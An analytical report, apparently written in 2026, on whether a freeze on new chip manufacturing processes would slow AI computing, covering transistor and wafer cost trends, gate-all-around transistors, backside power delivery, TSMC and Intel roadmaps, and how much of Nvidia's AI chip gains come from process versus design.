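A reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article suggests testing the claim by comparing two Nvidia graphics chips of about the same size. The AD102, made in 2022 on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, has almost ten times as many transistors as the GM200, a 28 nm chip from 2015. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured wafer prices of $3,000 for 28 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm, and Epoch AI estimates $18,500 for the variant closest to the AD102's. If yields were similar, the cost per transistor fell by 35%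 to 45% in seven years, or 6% to 8% a year, far slower than the old 20% to 30%. The cost probably kept falling slowly until about the 5 nm node, but it appears to have stayed the same or risen from N3 to N2.

### What Flamm's price indexes show

Flamm also examined chip prices, which outsiders can observe more easily than costs, for signs of the slowdown. Price cuts are hard to separate from changes in the product. A matched-model index does this by following the price of the same chip from one period to the next. A hedonic index statistically estimates what buyers pay for features such as speed, memory and power use, then calculates how the price of a chip with fixed features would have changed.

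| Product | Earlier change in price per year | Later change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM memory (Korean export prices) | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| Flash memory (Korean export prices) | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) |
| Foundry wafers, adjusted for quality | −16% (2004–2005) | −8% (2009–2010) |
| Intel desktop processors, hedonic index | −73% (1998–2001) | −3% (2010–2014) |

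If manufacturing costs were still falling by 20% to 30% a year, prices in a competitive market should have fallen at least as fast. By the 2010s, prices were falling much more slowly. The wafer series is the most relevant to the 28 nm dispute, but it ends in 2010, just before that node went into mass production.

The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel also used Intel's list prices, but found that prices adjusted for quality were still falling by about 40% a year between 2008 and 2012. They counted only newly launched chips because they believed that, around 2006, Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips and started giving large customers private discounts instead. Flamm tested this with 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 processors. If private discounts on older chips had grown, retail prices for those chips should have dropped further below list prices after 2006, but they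 didn't. The test is indirect, because nobody outside the deals knows what large computer makers paid.

We also can't tell from Flamm's indexes how much of the slowdown came from costs. Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. Some of the savings from cheaper transistors may have gone to Intel's shareholders.

### Why wafer prices rise when costs do not

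The same problem affects any estimate based on TSMC's prices. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). At that margin, a $30,000 wafer costs about $10,000 to make. An N2 wafer probably costs more, since Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in the average margin to growing N2 shipments. But if TSMC accepted a 50% margin, it could sell a wafer that costs $10,000 to make for $20,000, and its customers' cost per transistor would fall by a third without any change in the process.

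Costs also fall as a fab ages. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, explains that TSMC spreads the cost of equipment over five years and of buildings over ten. Once the equipment is paid off, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, and the foundry usually keeps part of the saving. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had estimated the price of a 7 nm wafer at $9,346 and a 5 nm wafer at $16,988, which made the cost of an equivalent chip almost the same, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. CSET assumed the same profit margin on every node, and Jones thinks its 5 nm price was too high. If so, 5 nm transistors were somewhat cheaper than 7 nm ones.

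TSMC now raises its prices every year. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) reports single-digit increases for 2026 on the 3 nm to 7 nm nodes. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports a basic increase of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes for 2027, plus another 10% to 15% for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first ordered. Some AI chip designers could therefore pay up to a quarter more for the same transistors.

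Those reports date from July. By November, foundries were telling chip designers to expect wafer prices to rise by 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TSMC was also reportedly asking for cash when an order exceeded the customer's credit limit, and checking how far along customers' data centres were before allocating capacity.

The price increases partly reflect costs such as more expensive equipment and new fabs. But TrendForce also points to AI demand, which is keeping capacity scarce. It expects the steepest increases on 8-inch wafers, an older size used for less advanced chips, even though the physics of those older processes has not changed. TSMC's increases may also let competitors charge more. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes discussion of whether Intel will follow.

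### Why AI chip designers still move to new nodes

Transistors account for very little of the price of an AI chip. At $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and 60 working chips per wafer, the silicon in an H100 costs about $290, while Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $34,000. The other 99% covers memory, packaging, testing, design and Nvidia's profit, so even a large increase in wafer prices has little effect on the chip's price.

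The energy savings can be worth more than the increase in the price of silicon. TSMC's next process for AI chips, A16, is rumoured to cost $45,000 per wafer, though Tom's Hardware advises readers to treat the rumour with caution. At 60 working chips per wafer, each chip's silicon would cost $750, or $250 more than at N2. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports TSMC's claim that A16 cuts power by up to 20% compared with a version of N2. An H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so a 20% saving would be worth $600, more than twice the extra cost of the silicon. A data centre with a fixed power supply could also run up to 25% more chips. Nvidia is reportedly the first A16 customer, and so far only AI chip designers seem to want it.

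Designers also want as much computing as possible in one package, so they have a reason to pay for density even when each transistor costs the same as before. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, and the largest GPUs already fill it, so fitting more transistors on a single piece of silicon requires a denser process. Spreading the work over more chips instead uses more energy because the data has to travel further.

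Chip designers don't have to pay for the newest process for every part of a processor. AMD, for example, uses it only for the computing cores and puts the circuits that move data in and out on separate pieces of silicon made with older processes.

### Would a node freeze keep computing expensive?

If N2 transistors cost at least as much as N3 transistors, stopping TSMC at N3 would not make transistors more expensive than moving to N2 would. Developers would lose N2's energy savings and extra density, but these lower the cost of running a data centre by less than the halving of transistor costs used to.

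The stall in transistor costs has not stopped AI computing from getting cheaper either. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 did 17 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016, although transistors became only slightly cheaper in those years. People who consider a freeze unnecessary because transistors have stopped getting cheaper are therefore relying on the price of transistors when the relevant price is that of computing.

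Computing could even become cheaper during a node freeze. As fabs paid off their equipment, the cost of making a wafer would fall by more than half. Samsung and Intel would have time to catch up with TSMC, and the competition could force all three to pass on more of the savings. Buyers of AI chips would benefit only modestly from cheaper wafers, because silicon is a small part of the price. They would gain more from an end to the shortage, which lets TSMC and Nvidia charge far more than their chips cost to make.

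A production halt would make that shortage worse, whereas a node freeze would allow manufacturers to relieve it by building more fabs for existing processes, as TSMC is already doing. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028.

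## How much do gate-all-around transistors and backside power still add?

The processes that a node freeze would block get much of their advantage from gate-all-around transistors and backside power. Gate-all-around transistors cut leakage by wrapping the gate around the whole channel. Backside power moves a chip's power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves the front for signal wires. With both changes and some further shrinking, TSMC expects its chips to become 2.3 times as energy-efficient between about 2024 and 2029. That is an improvement of roughly 18% a year, compared with 40% to 65% a year under Dennard scaling.

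### From flat channels to fins and sheets

Until about 2011, nearly all transistors were planar. The channel lay flat in the surface of the silicon between two contacts, the source and the drain, and the gate sat on top. The drain's electric field lowers the energy barrier that holds electrons back when the transistor is off. This hardly matters in a long channel, but in a short one the drain is close to the barrier, and current leaks through the silicon furthest from the gate.

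Engineers estimate how far the drain's influence reaches with a quantity called the natural length:

natural length = √(channel thickness × insulator thickness × permittivity ratio ÷ n)

The permittivity ratio compares how the channel and the insulator respond to an electric field, and n is roughly the number of sides on which the gate controls the channel. The drain's influence fades exponentially along the channel, so leakage is low when the channel is several natural lengths long. If nothing else changes, the natural length halves when the gate controls four sides instead of one, so the channel can be half as long for the same leakage.

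Intel took the first step at its 22 nm node with the finFET. The channel became a thin upright wall of silicon, and the gate covered its top and both sides. Only the base, where the wall joins the wafer, was left uncovered.

A gate-all-around transistor closes that gap. Commercial versions stack horizontal silicon sheets and wrap the gate around each one. To make them, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, dissolves the silicon-germanium, and fills the spaces with insulator and metal. Fabs can control the thickness of a grown layer more precisely than the width of an etched fin, so the channel can also be thinner, which shortens the natural length further. Samsung began producing these transistors in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025.

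Moving from fins to sheets improves transistors less than moving from flat channels to fins did. A fin already has the gate on both of its large faces, and a wide sheet is also controlled mostly through two faces, its top and bottom. Fins had also removed most of the leakage. Sheets mainly let manufacturers shorten the gate a little more without bringing the leakage back. They don't change the 60 mV limit, so they can't restart the earlier decline in supply voltage.

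Sheets also let designers choose the channel's width. The current a transistor can carry depends on how much of the channel's surface the gate covers. Fins on a given process all have the same height, so a designer who wants more current has to add a whole fin. If a transistor instead has three sheets, each 5 nanometres thick and 20 nanometres wide, the gate covers a total perimeter, in cross-section, of 3 × 2 × (20 + 5) = 150 nanometres. If the sheets are 40 nanometres wide, it covers 270 nanometres, and the transistor can carry about 1.8 times the current.

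The wider transistor charges a long wire faster, but it leaks more and takes more energy to switch. Designers therefore use wide sheets only in critical paths, where a delay would hold up the whole chip. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* says that N2X, a high-speed version of the company's N2, similarly gets half of its 10% speed gain from faster transistors that designers insert selectively into these paths.

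### Moving the power wires to the back

On an ordinary chip, the transistors lie beneath a dozen or more layers of metal wiring, and the supply current has to pass through all of them. The layers closest to the transistors have the thinnest wires and therefore the highest resistance. Power and signal wires also have to share the limited space in those layers.

Wires lose voltage equal to the current times their resistance, which engineers call IR drop. A chip whose transistors need 700 watts at 0.70 volts draws 1,000 amperes. If its supply wires have a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm, they lose 0.05 volts, so the power supply has to provide 0.75 volts, and the wires turn 50 watts into heat. Both losses grow as the supply voltage falls, because the same power needs more current.

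Backside power delivery gives the current a shorter route through thicker wires. A fab makes such a chip in five stages:

1. It builds the transistors and signal wires on the front of the wafer.
2. It bonds that front to a second wafer, which will hold the chip together from then on.
3. It turns the pair over and removes nearly all of the original wafer from behind. A standard wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, and less than one micrometre remains.
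4. It makes contacts through the remaining film to the transistors, and has to line them up with structures on the other side.
5. It lays thick power wires across the back and adds the terminals that connect the chip to its package.

The front then has more room for signals, so designers can pack circuits more tightly.

Putting power wires on the back of a chip is meant to save power, but it makes heat harder to remove, which is a drawback for chips that draw 700 watts or more. In an ordinary package, the thick silicon behind the transistors faces the cooler and spreads heat away from hot spots. A chip with power wires on the back sits the other way up, so heat has to cross the signal wiring, its insulation and the bonding layer before it reaches the supporting wafer and the cooler. The insulation conducts heat poorly.

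The extra bonding, thinning and patterning also cost money, and a mistake at this stage ruins a wafer that has already been through the whole front-side process. Designers face costs too. 李 explains in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that backside power usually requires changes to the transistors, the standard cells (the ready-made logic blocks that designers assemble into a chip) and the design process.

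### Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16

Intel was the first to sell chips with backside power. Its 18A process introduced gate-all-around transistors and backside power together. *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Intel is shipping 18A, while TSMC's A16 had not yet earned any revenue in November 2026.

Intel etches tiny holes through the silicon for its power lines, whereas TSMC exposes the transistors from below, according to heise online's *Chip production*. TSMC's vertical contacts then feed each transistor's source and drain directly, as 황 (2026) describes in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*. Direct contacts save the space that Intel's holes need beside the transistors, but they require more precise alignment. Intel plans to use direct contacts in its next process, 14A.

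A16 is essentially N2P, an improved version of N2, with the power wires moved to the back of the chip. Comparing the two therefore gives a fairly clean measure of what backside power adds. A16 is 8% to 10% faster or uses 15% to 20% less power, and it is 7% to 10% denser. No such measure exists for 18A. Intel claims up to 15% more performance per watt and 30% more density than Intel 3, but Intel 3 used fins and ordinary power wiring, so these figures combine the gains from gate-all-around transistors and backside power. They also start from a different baseline, so they can't show which company's process is better.

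TSMC tried to change as little as possible on the front of the chip. A16 keeps N2P's gate density, and customers with N2P designs may not need to rebuild their standard cells on a large scale. Even so, the extra work is worthwhile mainly for large, power-hungry chips. IT之家 reports that Nvidia will use A16 for its Feynman GPUs and that Apple, usually the first customer for a new TSMC process, is rumoured to be skipping it.

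Data centres are unlikely to have chips made on TSMC's A16 process before late 2027, although accounts of when production starts differ. In April 2026 TSMC's Kevin Zhang said that the process would be ready that year but that volume production would begin in 2027, when customers needed it (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026). In August 李 and 황 relayed Taiwanese press reports of volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to the latest account, from TSMC's Munich forum in November, A16 is ready, volume production should start around the end of 2026, and the first chips should appear about a year later. These dates are mostly compatible because they refer to different events. A wafer spends months in the fab, and AI chips then need packaging and testing.

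### The roadmap to 2029

Rißka's *TSMC Open Innovation Platform (OIP)* reports that TSMC held its first Munich forum on 24 November. The table combines the figures from that event, earlier TSMC figures and the N2 figures in heise online's *Global market leader*. "Chip" density is the density for TSMC's standard mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits.

| Process | Compared with | More speed at the same power | Or less power at the same speed | Density | Volume production |
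|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.15 times (chip) | Late 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | 18% | 36% | 1.15 times (chip) | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | 1.07–1.10 times (chip) | Around the end of 2026 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 1.02–1.03 times (logic) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.2 times (chip) | 2028 |
| A14, Munich figures | N2P | Up to 14% | Up to 23% | 1.28 times (SRAM) | 2028 |
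| A13 | A14 | Not published | Not published | 6% less area | 2029 |
| A12 | N3P | Not published | 2.3 times the energy efficiency | Not published | 2029 |

TSMC now releases a new process for phones and laptops every year, even if it is only slightly better than the last. It releases one for AI and other high-performance chips every two years, with backside power and larger gains. A16 and A12 are on the two-year schedule, so they matter most for AI, although AI designers can also use the yearly processes.

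A new process name can now mark a small step, as with TSMC's A13. TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area, so every length is about 3% shorter (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). A full generation under Dennard's rules halved the area. A13 is attractive because customers can move A14 designs to it with very little redesign.

A14 looks better, especially for memory. The SRAM cell had stayed the same size from N5 to N2, but TSMC said in Munich that A14 fits 48 megabits into a square millimetre, against about 38 for N2. Elektronikpraxis' *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) adds that A14's SRAM has 38% more bandwidth per unit of area than N2P's and is 24% more energy-efficient. Denser SRAM could let AI chips fetch less from external memory.

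Intel's roadmap has similar steps. Its 18A-P process, a refined version of 18A, corresponds roughly to TSMC's N2U. Intel said in 2025 that 14A would cut power by 25% to 35% compared with 18A and raise density by 30%. Samsung was first with gate-all-around transistors but struggled to win large customers for them. In plans it gave in 2024 and 2025, Samsung scheduled backside power for a version of its 2 nm process in 2027 and delayed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029.

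### Reading the manufacturers' figures

The speed and power figures are alternatives, so the gain in energy efficiency depends on which one the designer chooses. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* gives more exact figures for A14 against N2, with either 16% more speed at the same power or 27% less power at the same speed. The chip therefore does 1.37 times as much work per joule at the same speed (1 ÷ 0.73), but only 1.16 times as much at the higher speed.

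An AI chip designer would probably mix the two. A14 fits about 1.2 times as many transistors into the same area. If they all ran at the old speed, the chip would use 1.2 × 0.73 = 0.88 times as much power as before. The designer could use the remaining 12% to raise the clock speed. Interpolating between TSMC's two points gives about 6% more speed, so a chip of the same size and power would do roughly 1.2 × 1.06 = 1.27 times as much work. This gain is useful, but TSMC takes almost three years to deliver it.

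Manufacturers also choose which earlier process to compare a new one with. A14 uses 25% to 30% less power than N2, but only up to 23% less than N2P, which customers will already be using. For A12, TSMC published a large multiple relative to N3P, which is several steps older, but no percentage gain over A16. Such figures come from test designs at voltages the manufacturer selects. A finished AI chip also uses energy for memory and long wires, which benefit less from a new process.

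### Gains per year

Comparing processes released several years apart shows the average pace of improvement. If a process is G times as efficient as one released T years earlier, the average yearly gain is G^(1/T) − 1. From N3P to A12, efficiency rises 2.3-fold over five years, and 2.3^(1/5) is about 1.18, or a gain of 18% a year.

| Comparison | Gain in energy efficiency | Years | Gain per year |
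|---|---|---|---|
| One generation of Dennard scaling | 2.7 times | 2 to 3 | 40–65% |
| N16 to N7 | 2.2 times | About 3 | About 30% |
| N7 to A14 | 4.2 times | 10 | 15% |
| N3P to A12 | 2.3 times | About 5 | 18% |

All the TSMC figures apply when designers use the whole improvement to reduce power. If they used it to increase speed instead, the gain from N7 to A14 would be a factor of 1.83, or 6% a year.

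Backside power accounts for the apparent speedup in the last two rows. Judging by A16, moving the power wires to the back of a chip makes it 1.18 to 1.25 times as efficient. Without that move, the gain from N3P to A12 would be about 1.9-fold, or 13% to 14% a year, slightly below the average for the whole decade. Manufacturers can make the move only once, and although later versions may improve the backside wiring, they are unlikely to repeat the first gain.

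Density growth has slowed even more. According to TSMC, N7 fitted three times as much logic into the same area as N16, which was about three years older. A14 will fit a little over 1.2 times as much as N2, which is almost three years older. The yearly gain has therefore dropped from around 44% to about 7%.

### What could follow nanosheets

A14 is close to certain, since TSMC plans trial production in 2027 and is already preparing capacity. According to 张, chief executive C. C. Wei said on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call that more customers were taking part in A14's development than in N2's at the same stage. TSMC has also given dates for A13 and A12, but it has published less about their performance, and a plan for 2029 can still slip.

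High-NA lithography is the next big change in equipment. The width of the finest line a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Current EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. High-NA machines use the same light with an aperture of 0.55, so they can print lines about 40% narrower in a single exposure. They cost nearly twice as much as current machines, which cost $200 million. They also expose only half the area at a time, which is a drawback for large GPUs.

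TSMC decided that it could do without High-NA EUV machines for A14, A13 and A12. Zhang said in April that its engineers were still getting gains from current EUV machines and called High-NA very expensive. In October Wei said TSMC would start using High-NA in 2030, by which time he expects it to be mature and affordable enough for mass production. 郑 (2026) reports the same date in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC also plans to move to larger masks in 2031, which could restore the full exposure area. Intel intends to use High-NA earlier, for 14A, starting in 2027 or 2028.

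If governments tried to freeze chips by banning High-NA lithography machines now, Intel would have to rework 14A, but TSMC could still bring in every process it has announced up to 2029. To stop those, governments would have to regulate the processes or cut off current EUV machines, which would also limit how many chips fabs could make on existing nodes.

Manufacturers eventually hope to stack transistors. Ordinary logic needs two complementary types, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Today they sit side by side. Placing one on top of the other could save up to half the area, though in practice less, because wires still have to reach both. No large manufacturer sells such stacks yet, and the Belgian research centre imec has projected them for the early 2030s. Stacking would shorten some wires but do little to reduce the energy used each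 time a transistor switches.

New channel materials are less certain still. Silicon-germanium, which lets current flow more easily in one of the two transistor types, is the closest to being used because fabs already handle it. Materials such as molybdenum disulphide form sheets less than a nanometre thick, which would allow very short gates. Engineers have yet to show that they can grow these films without defects across whole wafers and connect them to metal with low resistance. TSMC has not announced a process that depends on them.

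### What a node freeze would forgo by 2030

A freeze imposed in December 2026 would leave N2, N2P and 18A in use. A16 is a borderline case because it is ready for production but no chip made with it is on sale.

If the freeze excluded A16, AI chip designers in 2030 would be using N2P instead of A12. N2P already provides a good part of the 2.3-fold gain over N3P, because it uses 36% less power than N3E, a slightly earlier version of N3P. Dividing 2.3 by 1.56 (1 ÷ 0.64) leaves a gain of about 1.5. Multiplying the separate gains from A14 and backside power gives a similar figure, 1.5 to 1.6. The freeze would make AI chips about two-thirds as efficient as they could otherwise be. If the rules allowed A16, the loss would shrink to a factor of about 1.3.

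For a developer with plenty of electricity, this would be a minor expense. A chip 1.5 to 1.6 times as efficient would cut an H100's five-year electricity bill by at most about $1,100, which is little compared with the chip's price. The loss matters much more where electricity is scarce. A data centre with a fixed supply could do 50% to 60% more computing with A12 chips than with N2P chips, if the rest of the system improved in proportion.

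However, few A12 chips would be running by then. If they follow A16's pattern and appear about a year after production starts, they will reach data centres in 2030 at the earliest, and most of the chips there will come from older processes. So the average loss across all AI computing in 2030 would be well below the 1.5-fold difference between the newest chips.

Whoever writes the rules would also have to define what counts as a new process. TSMC's N2U accepts designs made for N2P and gets its 8% to 10% power saving from many small adjustments, so TSMC could call it an improvement to an existing process, which fabs make all the time. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC estimates that chip designers can also save 7% of a chip's power without changing the process, by using better layout software and wiring choices.

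A longer freeze would leave chips further behind. At 15% to 18% a year, energy efficiency doubles every four to five years, so after ten years frozen chips would be behind by a factor of four or five. That assumes manufacturers could have kept up the pace through the 2030s, when they would need stacked transistors or something else still in the laboratory. The effect also depends on whether the freeze covers research. *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (TechNews, 2026) reports Wei's estimate that developing a process such as A14, building the fabs and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. If engineers could keep working while their processes stayed out of production, TSMC could introduce A14 soon after the freeze ended, but if they had to stop, the freeze would also delay the processes planned for the early 2030s.

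## How much of the improvement in AI chips comes from the manufacturing process?

AI chips have improved much faster than the manufacturing processes used to make them. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 can do about 5,000 times as many operations per second as its K20X of 2012. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes a factor of only 3 to the manufacturing process and nearly all the rest to design. But the process accounts for much more of the gain when both chips are compared using numbers of the same length.

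### Dally's five factors

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, plotted the peak inference speed of Nvidia's chips over 12 years. It rose 5,076-fold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Dally split this gain into five factors, whose product is 32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,800.

The factors multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings. A 4,800-fold gain is about 12.2 doublings, and the manufacturing process accounts for 1.6 of them, or 13%.

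| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Process, 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Die size | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |

Dally (2026) explained in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that the factor of 3 is a gain in performance per watt. The spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of 3 between 28 nm and 4 nm, although those names suggest a sevenfold shrink. Dally's figure is lower than TSMC's claims suggest. TSMC reports a 2.2-fold gain in efficiency from N16 to N7 alone, which leaves a factor of less than 1.4 for the steps from 28 nm to 16 nm and from 7 nm to 4 nm combined. However, TSMC's figures come from test designs, not finished chips.

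### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results. A circuit can multiply two binary numbers by long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and then adding the partial results. For 1011 × 1101 (11 × 13 in decimal), that takes 4 × 4 = 16 one-digit products. Two 32-bit integers need 32 × 32 = 1,024, or 64 times as many. AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which combine a few digits with an exponent, so the exact ratio differs, but the number of one-digit products still grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

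*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives energy and area figures for an old 45 nm process. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integer multiplication cuts the energy from 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 0.2 and the circuit area from 3,495 square micrometres to 282.

Storing and moving shorter numbers also takes fewer resources, but the savings are only proportional to the reduction in length, so a whole chip gains less than its multipliers do. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, rather than four times as fast. Dally counts a factor of 16 for the switch from 32 bits to 8 and a factor of 2 for the switch from 8 to 4.

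With 4 bits, a number can take only 16 values, so engineers have to place those values carefully. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, every group of 16 numbers has its own scale factor, so a group of small numbers gets finely spaced values. The scale factor takes up 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. Engineers also clip rare large values. Suppose a set of numbers runs from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all lie within 0.2 of zero. Sixteen values spread evenly over the full range are 0.107 apart. Clipping every outlier to 0.2 or −0.2 reduces the gap to 0.027. Dally estimates that clipping makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

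Using 4-bit numbers for inference caused a negligible loss of accuracy in Nvidia's tests. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) reports that the company's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model scored 81.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at both 16 bits and 4 bits. Training is more sensitive to rounding because it adjusts the weights in many tiny steps, so developers often use longer numbers for it. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as half as fast for training as for inference. Some of the 32-fold gain therefore doesn't apply to the training runs that most freeze proposals are meant to prevent.

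### Complex instructions, sparsity and die size

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to collect the numbers it needs. On a GPU at 45 nm, this takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition together take only 1.5. A chip that needs a new instruction for every such pair of operations uses 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic.

In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. Each instruction performs 128 operations and uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. The energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of about 14, close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

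Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that developers can delete them with little loss of accuracy. Hardware has trouble exploiting zeros in random places, so Nvidia requires a regular pattern, with at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. The developer deletes the smallest weights, trains the network a little more so that the remaining weights compensate, and stores those weights with a record of their positions. The chip then does half the multiplications. Models that aren't pruned this way get no benefit, and their peak on the B200 is 10,000 trillion operations per second.

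The last factor of 2 comes from using more silicon. A lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already took up 814. For the B200, Nvidia joined two dies of about that size with a fast link and sold them as one GPU. Dally admits this was cheating a little. The link speeds up communication between the dies, but otherwise a buyer would get much the same from two separate chips.

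### Testing the breakdown

Dally works for a chip designer and so has some reason to favour design. The factors are also rough. Formats, instructions, process and sparsity should together raise operations per joule 2,400-fold, but Dally puts the actual gain at 1,250-fold. The difference suggests that part of the gain in speed came from extra power. By Dally's figures, the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X, and the second die explains only half of that increase.

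Performance per watt also misses part of what a process contributes, because it leaves out density. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres for the 28 nm generation that included the K20X. The B200 has 208 billion on roughly 1,600 square millimetres, which is 29 times as many in total and 10 times as many per square millimetre. Nvidia could have built tensor cores at 28 nm, but a die of the same size would have held far fewer of them.

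The H100's improvement over the A100 depended on both chip design and transistor density. Nvidia (2022) splits the roughly sixfold gain into 22% more cores, a doubling of each core's speed, another doubling from using 8-bit numbers, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. It attributes the extra cores and faster clock, together a factor of 1.6, to the move from a 7 nm process to a newer one. But the faster cores needed transistors too, and the H100 has 48% more than the A100 on a slightly smaller die.

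The choice of speed measure matters even more. Dally's chart counts operations on 4-bit and 32-bit numbers equally, although a 4-bit operation does less work. One alternative is to multiply each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes and ignore speedups from sparsity. Another is to compare only 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the K20X and 62 trillion for the B200.

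| Measure of speed, K20X to B200 | Total gain | Process share, counting performance per watt (3 times) | Process share, counting density (10 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations, any length | 5,076 times | 13% | 27% |
| Operations × bits, without sparsity | 317 times | 19% | 40% |
| 32-bit operations only | 16 times | 40% | 83% |

The top row suits inference, where a 4-bit operation can often replace one that uses more bits. The bottom row probably overstates the role of the process, because designers stopped devoting transistors to 32-bit arithmetic once AI no longer needed much of it. Density also overstates what a process adds, since a chip with ten times as many transistors can run them all only if they are more energy-efficient. For AI as a whole, 20% to 40% seems a fairer estimate of the process's share of the improvement than 13%.

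Epoch AI's data on a wider range of chips are consistent with this. Performance at 16 bits has risen by 36% a year, which would be about 40-fold over 12 years. Epoch AI attributes this growth to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and design for AI, and treats tensor cores and special AI formats as additional gains. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that transistor counts double every 2.9 years and 32-bit speed doubles every 2.3 years, while clock speeds show no clear trend. More transistors could therefore explain about four-fifths of the growth in 32-bit speed.

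Tensor cores have followed a similar path since Nvidia introduced them. Between the V100 of 2017 and the B200, their 16-bit speed rose about 18-fold while the number of transistors rose tenfold, because chip area doubled and transistor density rose fivefold. The transistor count again doubled about four-fifths as many times as speed did. Tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits each brought a large jump in speed, but otherwise AI chips have become faster mostly by having more transistors.

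### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia's move from Hopper chips such as the H100 to Blackwell chips such as the B200 is the closest thing to a trial of a node freeze. Nvidia lists TSMC's 4N process for Hopper and 4NP for Blackwell. According to HWCooling's *Blackwell*, 4N is a customised version of TSMC's N5, and 4NP is a further tuning of 4N. The Next Platform reports that Nvidia was unable to use TSMC's 3 nm process, so staying on the same node was not entirely its choice.

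The table gives Nvidia's figures without sparsity. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP |
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | 2 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 5 petaflops |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | Not supported | 10 petaflops | 15 petaflops |
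| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |

At 8 bits, Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has 2.6 times as many transistors and draws 1.7 times as much power. Its speed per transistor is therefore no higher, while its speed per watt is about 1.5 times as high. Blackwell also supports 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed again. Each Blackwell die holds 30% more transistors than the H100's. Some of that increase may come from tuning the manufacturing process, so the comparison doesn't fully separate process improvements from other improvements.

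Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster than Blackwell at 4-bit calculations, with the same process and number of transistors. Nvidia achieved this partly by reducing the chip's other abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that its speed on 8-bit integers, a format that some older AI software uses, fell from 4.5 petaflops to 0.3. Nvidia can't make that trade again because there is almost no integer speed left to cut.

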